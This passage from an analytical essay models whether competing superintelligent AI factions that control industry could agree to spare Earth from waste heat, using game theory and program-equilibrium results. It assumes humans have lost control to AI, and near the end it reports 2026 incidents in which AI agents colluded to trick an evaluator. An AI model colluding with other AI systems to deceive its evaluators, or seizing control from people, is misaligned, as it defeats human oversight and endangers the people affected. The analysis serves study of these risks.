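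B needs A's consent to preserve Earth, but can shelter people without it as long as A doesn't attack the shelters. With shelters, a failure to coordinate would ruin the planet but might not kill everyone.

It is harder to judge whether the AIs could coordinate. *On Eating the Sun* distinguishes a world where agents compete for control from one where they coordinate and act like a single agent. Competing agents have a strong incentive to turn resources into machines quickly, while a coordinated world might be somewhat "environmentalist" and avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. Competition could give way to coordination if one side won or if the strongest players began to cooperate. Greenblatt points out that even if only some AIs want rapid expansion, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it.

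An agreement to leave Earth alone also doesn't require every faction to care about humans. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligences with no interest in people won't spare them any sunlight, two indifferent factions would have no reason to make one. But if B cares slightly and A doesn't, B could compensate A for joining. If both hold back equally, A loses only a few distant galaxies, so it should accept a small amount, although it might hold out for as much as B was willing to offer (own reasoning).

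### Binder's case that restraint is unstable

Binder doubts that anyone could hold back an automated economy for long. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build the factories in a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing it, and those countries would always be tempted, because allowing the robots would make them far richer within a few years.

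His argument is about growth in general, and only part of it applies to a reserve around one planet. A country that holds back its growth falls further behind every year, like the one in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that reinvests only half its output. But a faction that spares Earth can keep growing elsewhere. A ban on robots would fail if factories moved to a neighboring place that allowed them. Under an agreement to spare Earth, factories would move into space, which is the intended result.

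The temptation to break such an agreement would also fade as a faction's industry in space grew. By ignoring the heat limit, a faction could add roughly 119,000 terawatts (TW) of industry on Earth before its waste heat equalled all the sunlight the planet absorbs. That would be a hundredfold increase for a faction with 1,200 TW, but only a 1 percent increase about 13 doublings later, when it had 12 million TW in space (own calculations).

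If industry in space doubles every year or two, the dangerous period is therefore the first decade or two after industry reaches the heat limit on Earth. The factions would have to make and keep their agreement while most of their industry was still on Earth and their relative strength was changing quickly. Binder's point that an agreement must bind everyone also applies, since a single defector can overheat the planet.

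### Detecting and answering a violation

Heat is difficult to hide. Suppose that A and B may each release 600 TW on Earth, half of a 1,200 TW limit, and have little industry elsewhere. To gain a 1 percent advantage by cheating, A would need another 6 TW, nearly a third of the world's present energy use. If that heat came from 1,000 square kilometres of factories, it would be about 33 times as intense as the average sunlight on the ground, and infrared satellites would almost certainly detect it. Averaged over the whole planet, it would be only 0.012 watts per square metre, too little for B to notice in Earth's average temperature (own calculations). Preparations are easier to hide, since A could stockpile machine parts or perfect a faster factory design in secret and then expand suddenly.

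B's response has to be quick compared with the doubling time. Suppose A breaks the agreement and doubles every T on Earth, while B keeps doubling half as fast in space until it responds by expanding on Earth too. If B takes time L to respond, A gains L/(2T) doublings on B. The table gives A's lead ratio at that point (own calculations).

| Doubling time on Earth (T) | B responds after a week | B responds after a month |
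|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.007 | 1.03 |
| 1 month | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 10 days | 1.3 | 2.8 |

If A values Earth's survival at 0.1 points, as in the game above, the threat of this response deters A only if B can act within about four days for a T of one year, or about eight hours for a T of one month (own calculation). Software could react that fast, but B would also need factories on Earth ready to expand.

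If B expands in return, it punishes A without saving Earth. B would do better to destroy the forbidden factories before they produced much. That would save Earth and remove A's gain, but B would have to keep enough weapons nearby, and A might mistake them for preparations for a first strike.

### Compensating a faction that depends on Earth

The same rule can affect rivals unequally. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 units of industry, but A has 900 on Earth and B has only 100 there. They agree to stop expanding on Earth. If we ignore anything the factories on Earth send into space, A has 1,700 units and B has 7,300 after their industry in space doubles three times. The ratio of B's industry to A's eventually approaches nine to one (own calculation). A would rather have no agreement, even if it cares about Earth more than B does.

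If A asked B for 400 units of industry in space and B simply handed them over, A would have 1,400 units to B's 600 and could attack. To avoid this, A could give B 400 units on Earth in return, so that each had 500 units on Earth and 500 in space and neither was ever larger. They could exchange factories in small batches, so that neither had to trust the other with much at once. They would still learn much about each other's technology, and each would have to check what it received for sabotage (own reasoning).

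Giving A a larger share of the heat limit would be simpler compensation. If A received all of it instead of half, its industry on Earth could double once more. That wouldn't make up for a ninefold gap, but it might be enough if the two factions were more alike.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

AI factions might be able to make promises that people can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of program that cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

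CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. Suppose A submits CliqueBot in the game with a delay of three doublings. If B submits it too, both spare Earth and get 50.10 points. If B submits anything else, CliqueBot uses Earth, and B gets at most 50 points instead of the 88.9 that made defection attractive. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that this kind of cooperation is very fragile. Adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other defect.

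DupocBot is more robust. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on finding a proof about the other's. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which states that if a logical system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", it can also prove the statement. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

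If rivals could use such programs, the size of the temptation would no longer matter. Their concern for Earth would only need to outweigh the loss they share, which is also the condition for an AI with no rival.

The result depends on strong assumptions: there are two players, every program finishes running, the proof system never proves anything false, and each program receives the other's exact code. Even then, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the theory doesn't guarantee cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues consider full access to the code unrealistic in most settings, so they also study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation, and it also led to more cooperation when successful programs became more common over time.

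A faction would have to show that the code it revealed really controlled its factories and would still control them years later, whereas the programs in these games act only once. Revealing all its code would also help its rival find weaknesses and copy its technology. The two could limit this danger by jointly building a separate system, with code both could inspect, whose only job was to guard Earth (own suggestion). That system would need enough force to stop either faction.

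There is some evidence that AI systems cooperate without proofs. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others, although this seemed individually irrational. But those agents shared a goal, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how factions that want to defeat each other would act.

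### More than two factions

With more factions, each has more to gain, relative to its share, by defecting alone. If ten equal factions divide the resources in proportion to capacity, each gets 10 percent. A lone defector that gains three doublings on the others gets 47 percent, nearly five times as much. With two factions, the same lead less than doubles the defector's share. Having more factions also makes it more likely that at least one will break the agreement. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all do is 81 percent with two factions but only 35 percent with ten (own calculations). Yudkowsky similarly doesn't expect AI development to produce a varied set of superintelligences in which every one is too easygoing to use much sunlight.

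Proving good intentions is also harder with three players than with two. In one method, each player's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other player's program and acts on the result. With two players, the chain of simulations eventually ends. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). If ε is 1 percent, the tenth level alone would contain more than 900 simulations on average (own calculation).

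On the other hand, a larger group can better enforce an agreement. With only two factions, a defector that gets ahead is stronger than the one left to punish it. Among ten, a defector eight times as large as each of the others is still smaller than the other nine combined. The nine would also have longer to act, because a defector with a tenth of the industry on Earth would need 3.3 more doublings to reach a given heat output than all ten expanding together (own calculations). But each of the nine might prefer to leave the fighting to the rest, since a faction that fights loses industry that the others keep.

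More factions also make it more likely that at least one shelters people. If each of ten factions had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 65 percent (own calculation). That faction would still have to keep its rivals from seizing the shelters.
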